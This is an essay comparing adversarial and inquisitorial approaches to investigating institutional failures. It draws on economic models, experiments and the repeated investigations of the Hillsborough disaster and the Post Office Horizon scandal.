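Specialist boards do best when similar accidents recur. In 1992 the NTSB could not determine why Flight 585, a Boeing 737, had crashed. Two years later another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132 people. The investigators eventually traced that crash to the rudder, and in 2001 they revised their earlier finding and blamed the rudder for the Flight 585 crash too. Regular work also keeps a board's permanent staff in practice, an advantage that a temporary inquiry lacks.

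They also need preserved evidence. Ships began carrying voyage recorders only relatively recently, and Stoop and Kahan think this is partly why maritime investigators concentrated on human error, and therefore on blame. Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have shown the Cyber Safety Review Board how the hackers obtained the key, and the Board never found out.

The industry also has to want prevention enough to share what it knows. Airlines do, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers at all of them. Road accidents usually kill a few people at a time, and the police and insurers deal with most of them, so there has been much less demand for independent investigation. Expertise alone is also not enough. The Dutch Maritime Board, founded in 1909, consisted of shipping veterans who judged their own colleagues, and it avoided joining the independent transport board for several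 years.

The model is weaker when someone is hiding the truth. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but Salon reported that it rarely did so because it preferred to keep the parties' trust. According to the NTSB, the police or the FBI take the lead if the event turns out to be a crime. Technical specialists could have found the averaging error in Robodebt quickly. They would have been less suited to finding out why officials dropped their advice that the law had to change, because that required questioning the officials under oath.

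A board that avoids blame can still criticise management. From 1956 the Dutch railway board left others to discipline drivers and examined training, equipment and management responsibilities. It could say that a railway trained its drivers badly, but its purpose gave it little reason to name an executive who had read and ignored a warning about the training. The Cyber Safety Review Board likewise criticised Microsoft's culture without holding any particular executive responsible.

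Governments can run a separate criminal or civil case to settle personal responsibility, but the case and the safety investigation may interfere with each other. Witnesses have less reason to be frank with a safety investigator if a prosecutor may obtain the interview. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Embraces 'Urgent Need' for ICAO Task Force on Judicial Interference* (2010) backed a group of lawyers, police and industry experts to find a balance between safety investigations and prosecutions. Parties to a lawsuit, in turn, often have to wait for the NTSB to release data or wreckage. In the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the judge excluded all material from the official investigations, so the parties had to prove what had happened with other evidence.

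## What models and experiments show about finding hidden facts

Boeing took three years to give the NTSB a study relevant to the explosion of TWA Flight 800. An opponent with money at stake might have forced Boeing to hand it over sooner, or might never have learned that it existed. Psychologists were running experiments on this problem with law students in the 1970s, and economists have built simple models of it since the 1980s. Both compare a contest between interested parties with a search by a neutral investigator.

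### When silence gives a party away

Suppose a company received between zero and three warnings before an accident. It knows the number, can prove it, and wants people to think it was low. A company with no warnings will prove that, so an inquiry can assume that a silent company had at least one. A company with one warning then does better to prove it than to let people suspect two or three, and the same reasoning then applies to a company with two. Only a company with three warnings gains nothing by speaking, so the inquiry can conclude that a silent company had three.

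Economists call this unravelling. According to the *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), it requires that the party can prove any true fact and that the decision-maker believes the worst that is consistent with what has been proved.

In this example, the truth comes out without a rival. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this kind of reasoning to examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the issue and what each party wants. If she is naive or badly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explain that an unsophisticated decision-maker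 learns only what somebody gives her, so she is better off hearing from several people who want different things.

Fewer parties at a hearing have opposed interests than the number of lawyers suggests. Boeing and United, for example, had a shared interest in the Flight 585 investigation. Adding parties can even leave the decision-maker knowing less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when disclosing evidence is costly, because each party may disclose less if it expects others to do the work. The same could happen in an inquiry with dozens of core participants if each has to pay lawyers to search the same disclosed files. Adding parties does not have this effect when concealing evidence, rather than disclosing it, is costly.

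Unravelling also fails when the evidence may not exist. An investigator who assumes the worst about every gap, such as Microsoft's missing logs, will sometimes condemn a company that simply deleted old data. Even when the evidence is known to exist, players in laboratory versions of this game often don't disclose everything. Players judging the evidence are not suspicious enough of silence, and players with middling news would earn more if they revealed it more often. A chair with experienced counsel should be more suspicious than a student playing for small sums, but she also needs to know which records a company ought to have.

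### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. It finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is assumed to be, on average, as well informed as the parties. The burden of proof determines in advance how a party's silence will be interpreted, and the adversarial procedure can place that burden where it extracts the most information.

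In an invented example, a company is equally likely to have been warned about a danger or not. The company has conclusive proof of the truth 80% of the time, and the victims have it 20% of the time. Both can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. An investigator working alone finds the proof 50% of the time, the average of the two sides' rates, and otherwise has to guess, so she is wrong in 25% of cases.

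In this version, the parties bring the evidence, and the arbitrator rules against the company if nobody proves anything. A company that was warned always loses, even if the victims find nothing. A company that was not warned clears itself 80% of the time and loses unfairly the other 20%. Half the companies were never warned, so the arbitrator is wrong in 10% of cases.

The improvement comes entirely from putting the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence. If each side had proof half the time, the contest in this example would do no better than the investigator. An earlier version of Shin's paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), finds increasing marginal returns to improving an interested party's information, but not to improving the arbitrator's.

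This seems useful for inquiries into large institutions, which usually hold most of the records, but every error in the example falls on an innocent company that could not prove its innocence. An arbitrator has to decide for one side, while an inquiry can, and often should, report that the evidence does not settle the question. Holmes did something like shifting the burden when she rejected Musolino's undocumented claim to have delegated a review. That was reasonable because Musolino was a senior lawyer describing her own department's paperwork, but it would be much harsher on a former employee who no longer has access to the files.

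Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's prediction and found the opposite when nobody had revealed the decisive fact. In those cases, inquisitorial decision-makers were more accurate than adversarial ones. The adversarial decision-makers leaned more towards splitting the disputed sum equally, an approach poorly suited to a yes-or-no question such as whether somebody received a warning. In Shin's model, the arbitrator draws exactly the right conclusion from each side's silence, but people may be bad at that.

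### Why a single investigator may stop halfway

Shin assumes that the parties already have some information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get someone to look for information. As Beniers and colleagues restate the model, a decision-maker can keep things as they are or move in either of two opposite directions. In an inquiry, one direction might be to blame the managers more than people already do, and the other to blame them less.

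There may be evidence for moving a decision in each of two opposing directions. Somebody who searches for evidence on one side spends K in time and effort, and proves that side's case with probability x. If exactly one case is proved, the decision moves in that direction. If both or neither are proved, it stays the same. The decision-maker cannot base a contract on how hard somebody searched or what they found, so she can pay them only according to the decision.

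Suppose each search succeeds with probability x = 0.4, and a single investigator is paid whenever the decision moves. If she searches for one case, the decision moves with probability 0.4. If she searches for both, it moves when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search therefore raises her chance of being paid by only 0.08, or x(1−2x). It adds 0.24 because it may succeed when the first fails, but takes away 0.16 because both may succeed, in which case the two proofs cancel and she loses the reward. She needs a reward of at least K/0.08, or 12.5K, for the second search to be worth the effort.

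Two advocates are much cheaper. Each searches for evidence for one case and is paid only if the decision moves that way. An advocate who doesn't search never wins, while one who does wins with probability x(1−x), or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a reward of about 4.2K is enough to make searching worthwhile. On average, the two advocates together collect 2K, which just covers their costs, while the single investigator collects 6K for work that costs her 2K.

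| Chance of proving each case (x) | Investigator's gain from the second search | Reward she needs | Advocate's gain from searching | Reward each advocate needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 8.3K | 0.16 | 6.3K |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 12.5K | 0.24 | 4.2K |
| 0.5 | 0 | None is enough | 0.25 | 4K |
| 0.6 | −0.12 | None is enough | 0.24 | 4.2K |

At x = 0.5 the second search doesn't improve her chances, and above that it reduces them, so no reward of this kind will get her to search for both. The easier the evidence is to find, the worse the problem becomes. If she can see the result of one search before starting the other, the problem arises at any value of x, because once she has proved one case she can only lose by continuing.

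All of this assumes that the investigator's reward depends on the decision and not on the quality of the search. An investigator paid for thoroughness would have no reason to stop. Judges and NTSB investigators receive their salaries whatever they conclude, and other people can read their files and notice if they skipped an obvious line of inquiry. The model is therefore a weak argument against a salaried chair. It is a stronger argument against an investigator whose reputation or next job depends on a striking conclusion, because evidence for the other side would make the conclusion less striking.

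*Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to contracts in which pay also depends on the information a searcher provides. It finds that partisans keep some of their advantage, because they still cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially if each argues for one side. Bereaved families and accused managers are partisans of this kind, and their willingness to search for little or no pay is a better reason to involve them than the supposed laziness of neutral investigators.

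The order of the searches matters too. Beniers and colleagues give the advocates two periods in which to search. If one advocate finds proof early, the other can no longer win outright and can only restore the status quo. She will give up unless she is also rewarded for that outcome. But if she is paid whenever the status quo is kept, she may collect the reward without having searched. Beniers and colleagues propose that one advocate search first and the other start once the result is known, with the second advocate's reward depending on that result. In the example above, the second advocate then needs a reward of only 2.5K. The drawback is that the process takes longer or each side has less time to search.

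### Money and cross-examination

The two advocates in the model can search equally well, but in practice one may work for a large company and the other for a family. Demougin and Deffains find in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial procedure always reaches a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation. When the parties investigate, each side's wealth limits what it can find, which may produce large inequalities.

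Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the two regimes as a problem in statistics. They assume that parties have better information and that an ideal inquisitor is neutral. In the adversarial regime, each party presents its most favourable piece of evidence, and the court works from the difference between the two extremes. An inquisitor instead averages all the evidence in her sample. Neither method is always better. Using extremes works only if both sides have searched about equally hard, because a party that looks through a thousand documents will usually find a more helpful one than a party that looks through ten. Averaging avoids this problem, but only if the inquisitor received a fair sample of the documents.

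*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) uses a model to test whether cross-examination can make up for a lack of documents, and finds that this depends on what comes afterwards. Cross-examination might seem enough because a lawyer needs only a witness and some good questions, and the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought it the greatest engine ever invented for discovering truth.

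In their model, the parties cannot lie outright but can leave evidence out. Suppose a claimant has produced one helpful document and the court is about to find in his favour. He may also be hiding a decisive one. The other side's lawyer cross-examines him to suggest that he is hiding something, which exposes some dishonest claimants and makes some honest ones look dishonest. Because the lawyer chooses the questions to win the case and not to inform the court, the most effective questioning does just enough to change the court's mind. The court then makes fewer errors in favour of claimants but more in favour of defendants, so it is no more likely to be right than before.

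The claimant anticipates this and expects to win less often, so he spends less on looking for evidence, and decisions get worse on average. Letting his own lawyer question him again partly offsets this. For a given amount of evidence, the two rounds of questioning together produce fewer errors than no questioning, though the claimant still has less reason to search. Fluet and Lanzi think questions from the court can serve the same purpose as questions from his lawyer.

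For British inquiries, this suggests that a chair who lets core participants' lawyers cross-examine a witness should nearly always let the witness's own lawyer follow, or have counsel ask the follow-up questions. The effect on the search for evidence probably matters less, because a hospital or company already has its records, though it might keep fewer in future.

### Law students with a weak case

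The best-known experiment on how hard advocates search for evidence is in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). In it, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. During a quarrel in a tavern, a man knocked his friend down and threw something towards him, and the friend stabbed the man with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

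The students had five chances to buy facts about the case, and each additional fact cost more points than the last. They believed that unspent points would earn them money, so spending points stood in for spending time and effort. The experimenters told half the students to help one of the two men, and part of these students' pay depended on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. They also told each student that the opposing lawyer was either a partisan or a helper of the court. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable.

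When half or more of the facts favoured their side, partisans did not search significantly harder than neutral lawyers. When only a quarter did, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts against a neutral opponent and 27.5 against another partisan. Neutral lawyers with the same mix of facts bought 19.0 and 21.5 respectively. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral lawyers stop once they feel sure what happened, while partisans who are losing have to keep searching until they have enough to argue with.

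The students then chose which facts to give the judge. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix they had found. Lind and colleagues combined the students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both sides:

- Two neutral lawyers who found a 25–75 split presented a 25–75 split.
- Two partisans who found a 25–75 split presented about 36–64, because the one with the weak case had searched harder. An even split stayed about even.
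- A partisan facing a neutral lawyer always moved the evidence the partisan's way. An even split became 60–40, and a 75–25 split in the partisan's favour became 88–12.

The extra effort in a contest changed the balance of the evidence the judge received but not the amount. Pairs in every condition presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between conditions. Whether the change in balance is good depends on how well the first evidence represents the truth. If an early search happened to turn up mostly damaging documents, a determined defender would correct the picture. But if the documents were damaging because the managers really were at fault, the same defender would make the case against them look weaker than it was. A judge who sees a 36–64 split cannot tell which has happened.

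Lind and colleagues warn that their results apply to a real legal system only so far as it resembles the pure types they tested. One difference that matters a lot for inquiries is that their inquisitorial condition used two neutral lawyers buying facts separately, whereas a chair usually relies on one team, whose members can share a blind spot. An inquiry at which a company has a large legal team and nobody else does is quite close to the mixed pairs, in which a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, an arrangement that skewed the evidence every time.

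The same three researchers had reported a year earlier that decision-makers were less swayed by their initial bias when they heard two opposing presenters instead of one. That is a reason to let somebody argue the other side even if they bring no new facts. Doing so would matter most when the chair has already formed a theory, as Rand had about Landreville.

### When only one side has the evidence

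Both students in Lind and colleagues' experiment could buy facts from the same supply, but in most inquiries into a large institution, the institution holds nearly all of the facts. An experiment published in 2000 by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek is more useful here because they varied who knew what.

In the adversarial version, two parties controlled all the questioning and evidence, and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial one, the referee controlled the questioning, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. One party deserved to lose and held information that would discredit him.

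When only the party hiding the information knew about it, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue about what was hidden, the adversarial procedure did better. This is probably because an opponent with a clue knows what to ask and badly wants the answer. An opponent without one doesn't know what to ask, whereas a neutral referee can at least question everybody broadly.

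Dewatripont and Tirole's model produces a similar result if the two sides have unequal access. Suppose the company's chance of proving its case stays at 0.4, but the families' chance falls to 0.05 because they cannot see the files. An advocate for the families then wins with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and needs a reward of about 33K to make the search worthwhile, while the company's advocate needs only about 2.6K. Doubling the families' funding would barely help, because their problem is access to the files rather than a lack of lawyers.

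A clue therefore helps the opponent more than the right to ask questions does. It can come from a whistleblower, a record kept by a third party, or documents that the inquiry compels and then shares. The Australian senators who questioned Golightly about Robodebt had no such clue. Early disclosure brings core participants in a British inquiry part of the way from the position of Block and colleagues' uninformed opponent to that of the informed one.

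This depends on the institution handing over the right documents. A party that chooses which files to disclose can withhold every clue. The inquiry's investigators need to search the institution's systems themselves, or at least check that the institution's searches were complete, before anyone cross-examines witnesses on the results.

Expert evidence is a partial exception. In an experiment that Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins published in 2008, competition between two experts made both more truthful and helped their listeners make better decisions. The second expert already knew enough to contradict the first. An outside engineer could contradict a manufacturer's engineer after seeing the same test data, but not after seeing only the manufacturer's summary.

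### Which procedure people think is fair

Lind and colleagues also asked their students how fairly the other lawyer had behaved. Neutral lawyers thought partisan opponents less fair than neutral ones, unless the facts supported the partisan's side. Partisans thought partisan opponents less fair only when the facts were against their own side, so the students' answers seem to have depended partly on whether they were losing.

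Thibaut and Walker collected this and related experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975). Diamond and Zeisel, in their *Book Review*, call it a "bold attempt" to compare the actual and perceived merits of the two systems. The best-known result is that people tended to rate adversarial procedures as fairer, even when they lost. One explanation is that they value control over how their case is presented.

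This supports giving bereaved families their own lawyers, and is consistent with what Ellul told MPs about how much families value being heard. But people cannot rate the fairness of evidence they never learn about. A family may leave a hearing satisfied that its lawyer asked every question on the list, even though nobody searched the server that holds the most important document. A chair should not treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that the findings are right.

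### From the laboratory to a large institution

Lind and colleagues' experiment, in which students bought facts about a tavern fight, was very different from an inquiry into a hospital trust. The facts were ready-made, and other students had already rated how favourable each one was. Investigators in a real inquiry may read a memo several times before they realise that it matters. Witnesses forget, or have had years to agree on a story. The students also risked only small sums, while an executive may risk losing a career or being prosecuted, and could have much stronger reasons to hide things.

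The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over to real inquiries. One example is the shift of 11 percentage points under party-led questioning, when the students turned 25–75 into 36–64. Some of these comparisons also rest on as few as five or eight pairs. The main result of the experiment by Block and colleagues is more likely to carry over, because people outside the laboratory also cannot ask about a document that they have no reason to think exists.

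The models also cover a narrower range of questions than inquiries do. Most of them end with a decision for one side in a dispute that has a single true answer. This is similar to deciding whether a minister saw a warning, but very different from explaining why a department ignored warnings for four years. Evidence that blames the managers and evidence that excuses them may both belong in that explanation. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, two such proofs cancel each other out. A good report would include both, and a chair who is free to write one needs advocates less than the model implies.

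People within a large institution also know different things and want different outcomes, whereas the models treat "the company" as a single player that knows everything in its files and wants one outcome. Engineers may have written a warning that executives ignored, and the two groups will want different things once the blame starts. This makes the institution's hold on the evidence weaker than it looks, because an engineer who fears being blamed for the executives' decision can be the opponent with a clue, but only if he has his own lawyer and can speak without losing his job.

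## What happened when the same failure was examined in different ways

Unlike investigators in an experiment, real inquiries never all work from the same facts, but sometimes several bodies investigate the same failure in turn. Two British failures have each been investigated many times: the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football ground, and the Post Office's use of a faulty accounting system, Horizon, to accuse its branch managers of theft.

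### Hillsborough

On 15 April 1989 Liverpool were playing Nottingham Forest at Hillsborough, in Sheffield. A dangerous crowd built up outside the turnstiles at the Liverpool end, and the officer in charge, Chief Superintendent David Duckenfield of South Yorkshire Police, ordered an exit gate opened. Nobody closed the tunnel leading from the gate to two fenced pens that were already full. Ninety-seven people died, the last of them in 2021. During the crush, Duckenfield told football officials that supporters had forced the gate.

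Two days later, the government appointed Lord Justice Taylor to investigate. He had two expert assessors but no statutory powers. Another force, West Midlands Police, collected evidence for him. He heard 174 witnesses over 31 days, and lawyers for the bereaved, the police and the football club took part. In his interim report, published in August 1989, less than four months after the disaster, Taylor concluded that the main reason for the deaths was the failure of police control. He rejected Duckenfield's story about the gate and called most of the senior officers "defensive and evasive" witnesses. His final report, in January 1990, was mainly about safety at sports grounds.

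No later investigation has overturned Taylor's main finding. But he did not expose that South Yorkshire Police and its solicitors had edited many officers' written recollections before passing them on.

The first inquests did much worse than Taylor, even though the coroner could compel witnesses and Taylor could not. The coroner, Stefan Popper, accepted medical evidence that everyone who died had suffered fatal injuries by 3.15 p.m., and he excluded evidence about what happened after that. The jury therefore could not consider whether a better emergency response would have saved anyone. At the early hearings, West Midlands officers read out summaries about each victim, and families could not question the witnesses whose accounts were summarised. At the main hearings, one barrister represented 43 families, who had no legal aid. In March 1991 the jury returned a majority verdict of accidental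 death. The verdict was easy to read as clearing the police, although it did not strictly contradict Taylor, because an accident can result from negligence.

In 1997 a new home secretary asked Lord Justice Stuart-Smith whether there was important evidence that had not been put before earlier investigations. He read documents and met families privately, without public hearings or powers of compulsion. At the start he asked a bereaved father whether the other families would turn up at the last minute, like Liverpool fans, a remark for which he later apologised. In February 1998 he reported that nothing justified a new inquiry or new inquests. He knew about the edited statements but concluded that they had not misled Taylor. He also dismissed evidence that Kevin Williams, aged 15, had been alive well after 3.15, although an off-duty police officer said he had felt a pulse.

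The next investigation, by the Hillsborough Independent Panel, also worked from documents but reached the opposite conclusion. The government set up the Panel in 2009, after crowds at the twentieth-anniversary memorial service interrupted a minister, Andy Burnham, with calls for justice. James Jones, the Bishop of Liverpool, chaired it, and its members included a doctor, an archivist, a criminologist and a lawyer who had acted for families in other cases. The Panel held no public hearings and could not compel anyone to cooperate, but its job was to get the records disclosed, and it obtained about 450,000 pages.

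In September 2012 the Panel reported that 164 police statements had been substantively amended, and that 116 of them had been changed to remove or alter unfavourable comments about the policing. Its medical member re-examined the post-mortem records and found that 41 of the victims might have survived with better treatment, which removed the basis for the coroner's cut-off time. Three months later the High Court quashed the original verdicts.

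Sir John Goldring, a retired appeal judge, opened the new inquests in March 2014. They had the same basic form as the first, a coroner sitting with a jury, but this time the state paid for the families' lawyers, there was no 3.15 cut-off, and the jury had far more evidence. In April 2016 the jury concluded that all the victims had been unlawfully killed, that supporters' behaviour had played no part, and that mistakes by the ambulance service had contributed to the deaths.

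At the hearings, Duckenfield also accepted that his failure to close the tunnel was the direct cause of the deaths, an admission that the Panel could not have found in an archive. He made it under questioning by the barrister for the Police Federation, whose rank-and-file members had good reason to separate their own conduct from their commander's. So the most important admission came from the opposing interests of police officers, as well as from pressure by the families' lawyers.

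### The prosecutions and the police watchdog

The criminal courts had to answer a harder question and reached different results. A jury acquitted Duckenfield of gross negligence manslaughter in 2019, after an earlier jury failed to agree. He did not give evidence at either trial. The charge covered only 95 deaths because, under the law in 1989, nobody could be prosecuted over a victim who died more than a year and a day after the disaster, as IOPC's *About the Hillsborough investigations* explains. The football club's former secretary, Graham Mackrell, was convicted of a health and safety offence.

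In 2021 prosecutors tried two retired officers and the force's former solicitor for perverting the course of justice by altering the statements. The judge stopped the trial. He ruled that Taylor's inquiry had been an administrative exercise without statutory powers, so it was not part of the course of public justice that the offence protects.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, published its last major report on Hillsborough in December 2025. It had run its own inquiry into the aftermath and managed the police side of Operation Resolve, a wider criminal investigation. IOPC's *New Hillsborough report* (2025) summarises 161 investigations into 352 complaints and conduct matters. The investigations found 327 amended statements, over 100 more than were previously known. Twelve officers, including South Yorkshire's chief constable, would have had a case to answer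 for gross misconduct if they had still been serving.

Its most important new finding was about West Midlands Police, whose work nobody had properly investigated before. The IOPC called the force's investigation "wholly unsatisfactory and too narrow", and found evidence that two of its senior officers had favoured South Yorkshire Police. This matters for all the early investigations, because West Midlands officers had gathered evidence for both Taylor and the first coroner. But nobody will be able to contest these conclusions at a disciplinary hearing, and in some complaints the evidence was too incomplete for the IOPC to decide either way.

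### The Post Office prosecutions

Post Office branches began using Fujitsu's Horizon system in 1999. When it showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to cover it. Many subpostmasters were accused of theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as private prosecutions, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Defendants had the right to disclosure and to a trial, but these rights protected them much less than they should have. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge,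 so no court tested the data in their cases.

Seema Misra did contest her case, in 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for wider records about Horizon and did not get what they needed. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence supporting the system, and the judge sent Misra to prison while she was pregnant. In effect, these trials put the burden of proof on the side without the evidence, the opposite of what Shin's model implies they should do.

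### Second Sight

By 2012 a group of MPs was pressing the Post Office to let outsiders look at Horizon. The Post Office commissioned Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, which worked from subpostmasters' cases and whatever internal material the Post Office provided. The firm had no legal powers, and it was investigating the organisation that had hired it.

In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had found no system-wide problem so far, but it disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches. Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, then asked who had told the firm about them. It was Jenkins, who had not mentioned known defects when giving evidence for the prosecution. Clarke advised that Jenkins's credibility as an expert was fatally undermined. The Post Office stopped relying on him, but people he had helped to convict did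 not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. In 2015 it told MPs that the Post Office was withholding prosecution files the firm needed. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recounts that the Post Office dismissed the firm and ended the scheme that year. Second Sight had still achieved more than hundreds of criminal cases. It could ask the engineers a general question about faults, whereas a defendant had to know which fault to ask about. But it could not make the Post Office answer, and its client could end the work when the questions became inconvenient.

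### *Bates v Post Office*

The subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, then sued. Their case, *Bates v Post Office*, became a group action in 2017 with about 550 claimants. A commercial funder paid their costs in return for a share of any winnings. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case.

Mr Justice Fraser tried the issues in stages. In March 2019 he ruled that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith under their contracts. The Post Office applied to have him removed for bias and failed. The next trial was about Horizon itself. Court-ordered disclosure gave the claimants access to Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. The log let their computer expert look for faults that no single subpostmaster could have seen from a branch.

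The claimants also called Richard Roll, a former support engineer at Fujitsu, who described how its staff could change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. Fujitsu's witnesses had to correct their evidence on this. In December 2019 Fraser found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that there was a material risk that its faults had caused the shortfalls.

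The parties had settled five days before that judgment, for £57.75 million, most of which went on costs and the funder's share. The settlement cancelled further trials, so the court established that Horizon was unreliable but not which executives, lawyers and officials had known this, or when. A civil judge also could not overturn convictions. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

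### Sir Wyn Williams's inquiry

In 2020 the government asked Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, to lead a non-statutory inquiry. The minister responsible, Paul Scully, later said he had chosen this form "purely and simply for speed", according to the Institute for Government. Bates's group refused to take part because the inquiry had weak powers and a narrow remit. In June 2021, after the appeal judgment, the government made it statutory and widened its terms. The conversion caused delay, so starting with a non-statutory inquiry did not save the time Scully had hoped for.

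The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reports 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses who gave oral evidence and 274,604 documents disclosed to core participants. Its powers let it question executives, lawyers, investigators and ministers who had not been questioned in the civil trials, but those powers had limits. The Post Office disclosed some documents so late that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, had to postpone hearings. The Post Office's former general counsel, Jane MacLeod, who lives in Australia, refused to give oral evidence, and he had no adequate means of compelling her. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal.

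Sir Wyn published the first volume of his report, on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, in July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports his findings that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of their experiences. He also found that Post Office bosses had maintained that the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. Fraser's judgments had dealt with contracts and software, so they contained no comparable account of how subpostmasters had suffered.

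The other five volumes cover the history. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), published in July, he admitted that his plan to finish them in about 12 months had been too optimistic, and said they were "still some months away". He had sent warning letters for two volumes and expected to send the rest over the following months. He intends to publish all five together because readers could not properly understand four of them separately. That is reasonable for a single story about who knew what, but the subpostmasters are still waiting for those findings almost two years after the hearings ended.

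The police are also waiting for the final report. Rowe writes that they are concentrating on 15 suspects and will set out their timetable once they have assessed it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (2026) announces another independent investigation, into software that branches used before Horizon.

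### What made the difference

Among these investigations, no single design feature reliably separates those that succeeded from those that failed.

| Investigation | Public hearings | Power to compel | Lawyers for those harmed | Found the institution at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| First inquests | Yes | Yes | One barrister for 43 families | No |
| Stuart-Smith | No | No | No hearings to attend | No new case to answer |
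| Independent Panel | No | No | No hearings to attend | Yes |
| New inquests | Yes | Yes | Yes, with public money | Yes |
| Post Office prosecutions | Yes | Yes | Yes, of varying quality | No |
| Second Sight | No | No | Some paid advice in the mediation scheme | Partly |
| *Bates v Post Office* | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a commercial funder | Yes |
| Sir Wyn's inquiry | Yes | From June 2021 | Yes | Yes, in the first volume |

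The two sets of Hillsborough inquests are the most useful pair to compare. Both had a coroner, a jury and powers of compulsion, but they came to opposite conclusions about the police, so the general form of an inquest cannot explain the difference. Stuart-Smith and the Panel are also comparable, because both worked mainly from documents, without powers of compulsion or public hearings. The Panel had more people, more time and more kinds of expertise. Their tasks also differed. Stuart-Smith was looking for new evidence strong enough to change settled conclusions, while the Panel had to disclose the records and explain what they added to public understanding. Someone who considers only whether an old verdict must be overturned can easily treat 100 edited statements as a side issue.

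The power to compel evidence mattered most when an institution was still resisting. Second Sight could not get the prosecution files, but the claimants in *Bates* could ask a judge to order disclosure. The Panel managed without such powers because the government that set it up wanted the records released. Popper had powers and used them within limits he set himself.

Access to internal records is a more plausible explanation for the different results than any column in the table. The Panel had the police archive and Fraser had Fujitsu's error log, and both greatly changed what people knew. Even so, Taylor found the main cause of the Hillsborough disaster without the complete archive, because thousands of people had seen what happened and cameras had filmed it. Nobody could watch Horizon produce a false shortfall in the same way, so the subpostmasters depended far more on the institution's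 files. Access also wasn't enough for Stuart-Smith, who had statements that had been edited but saw little significance in them.

Time helped in some ways. By 2009 most of the senior officers had retired and ministers had less to lose from disclosure. Roll had left Fujitsu long before he spoke publicly. But delay also meant that witnesses died and officers escaped discipline. Eleven years passed between Stuart-Smith's report and the Panel's appointment, and time alone would not have opened the archive if the families had given up.

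Pressure from the people harmed was behind nearly all the later investigations, but it did not determine what investigators concluded. The Hillsborough families' campaign led to both Stuart-Smith's scrutiny and the Panel, and pressure from subpostmasters and MPs led to the review that the Post Office then shut down.

We cannot separate these causes using two cases that were chosen because early investigations failed. The favourable conditions tended to occur together. By the time families had funded lawyers, they also had the Panel's documents, a sympathetic public and a government that wanted the matter settled. Later investigators also built on earlier work. Goldring's jury sat after the Panel had published its findings, and Sir Wyn could start from Fraser's.

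The choice of cases also creates a bias. People remember Hillsborough and Horizon because campaigners eventually proved the official account wrong. If an early inquiry was right, there was usually no reason to hold another, and if it was wrong but nobody could afford to fight it, the error may still stand. The Institute for Government notes that the inquiries into infected blood and the policing of the Orgreave miners' picket also followed several investigations that had failed to resolve the matter. Adding these cases would be useful but would not remove the bias. A fair test would need a sample of failures chosen before anyone knew how the first investigation had turned out.

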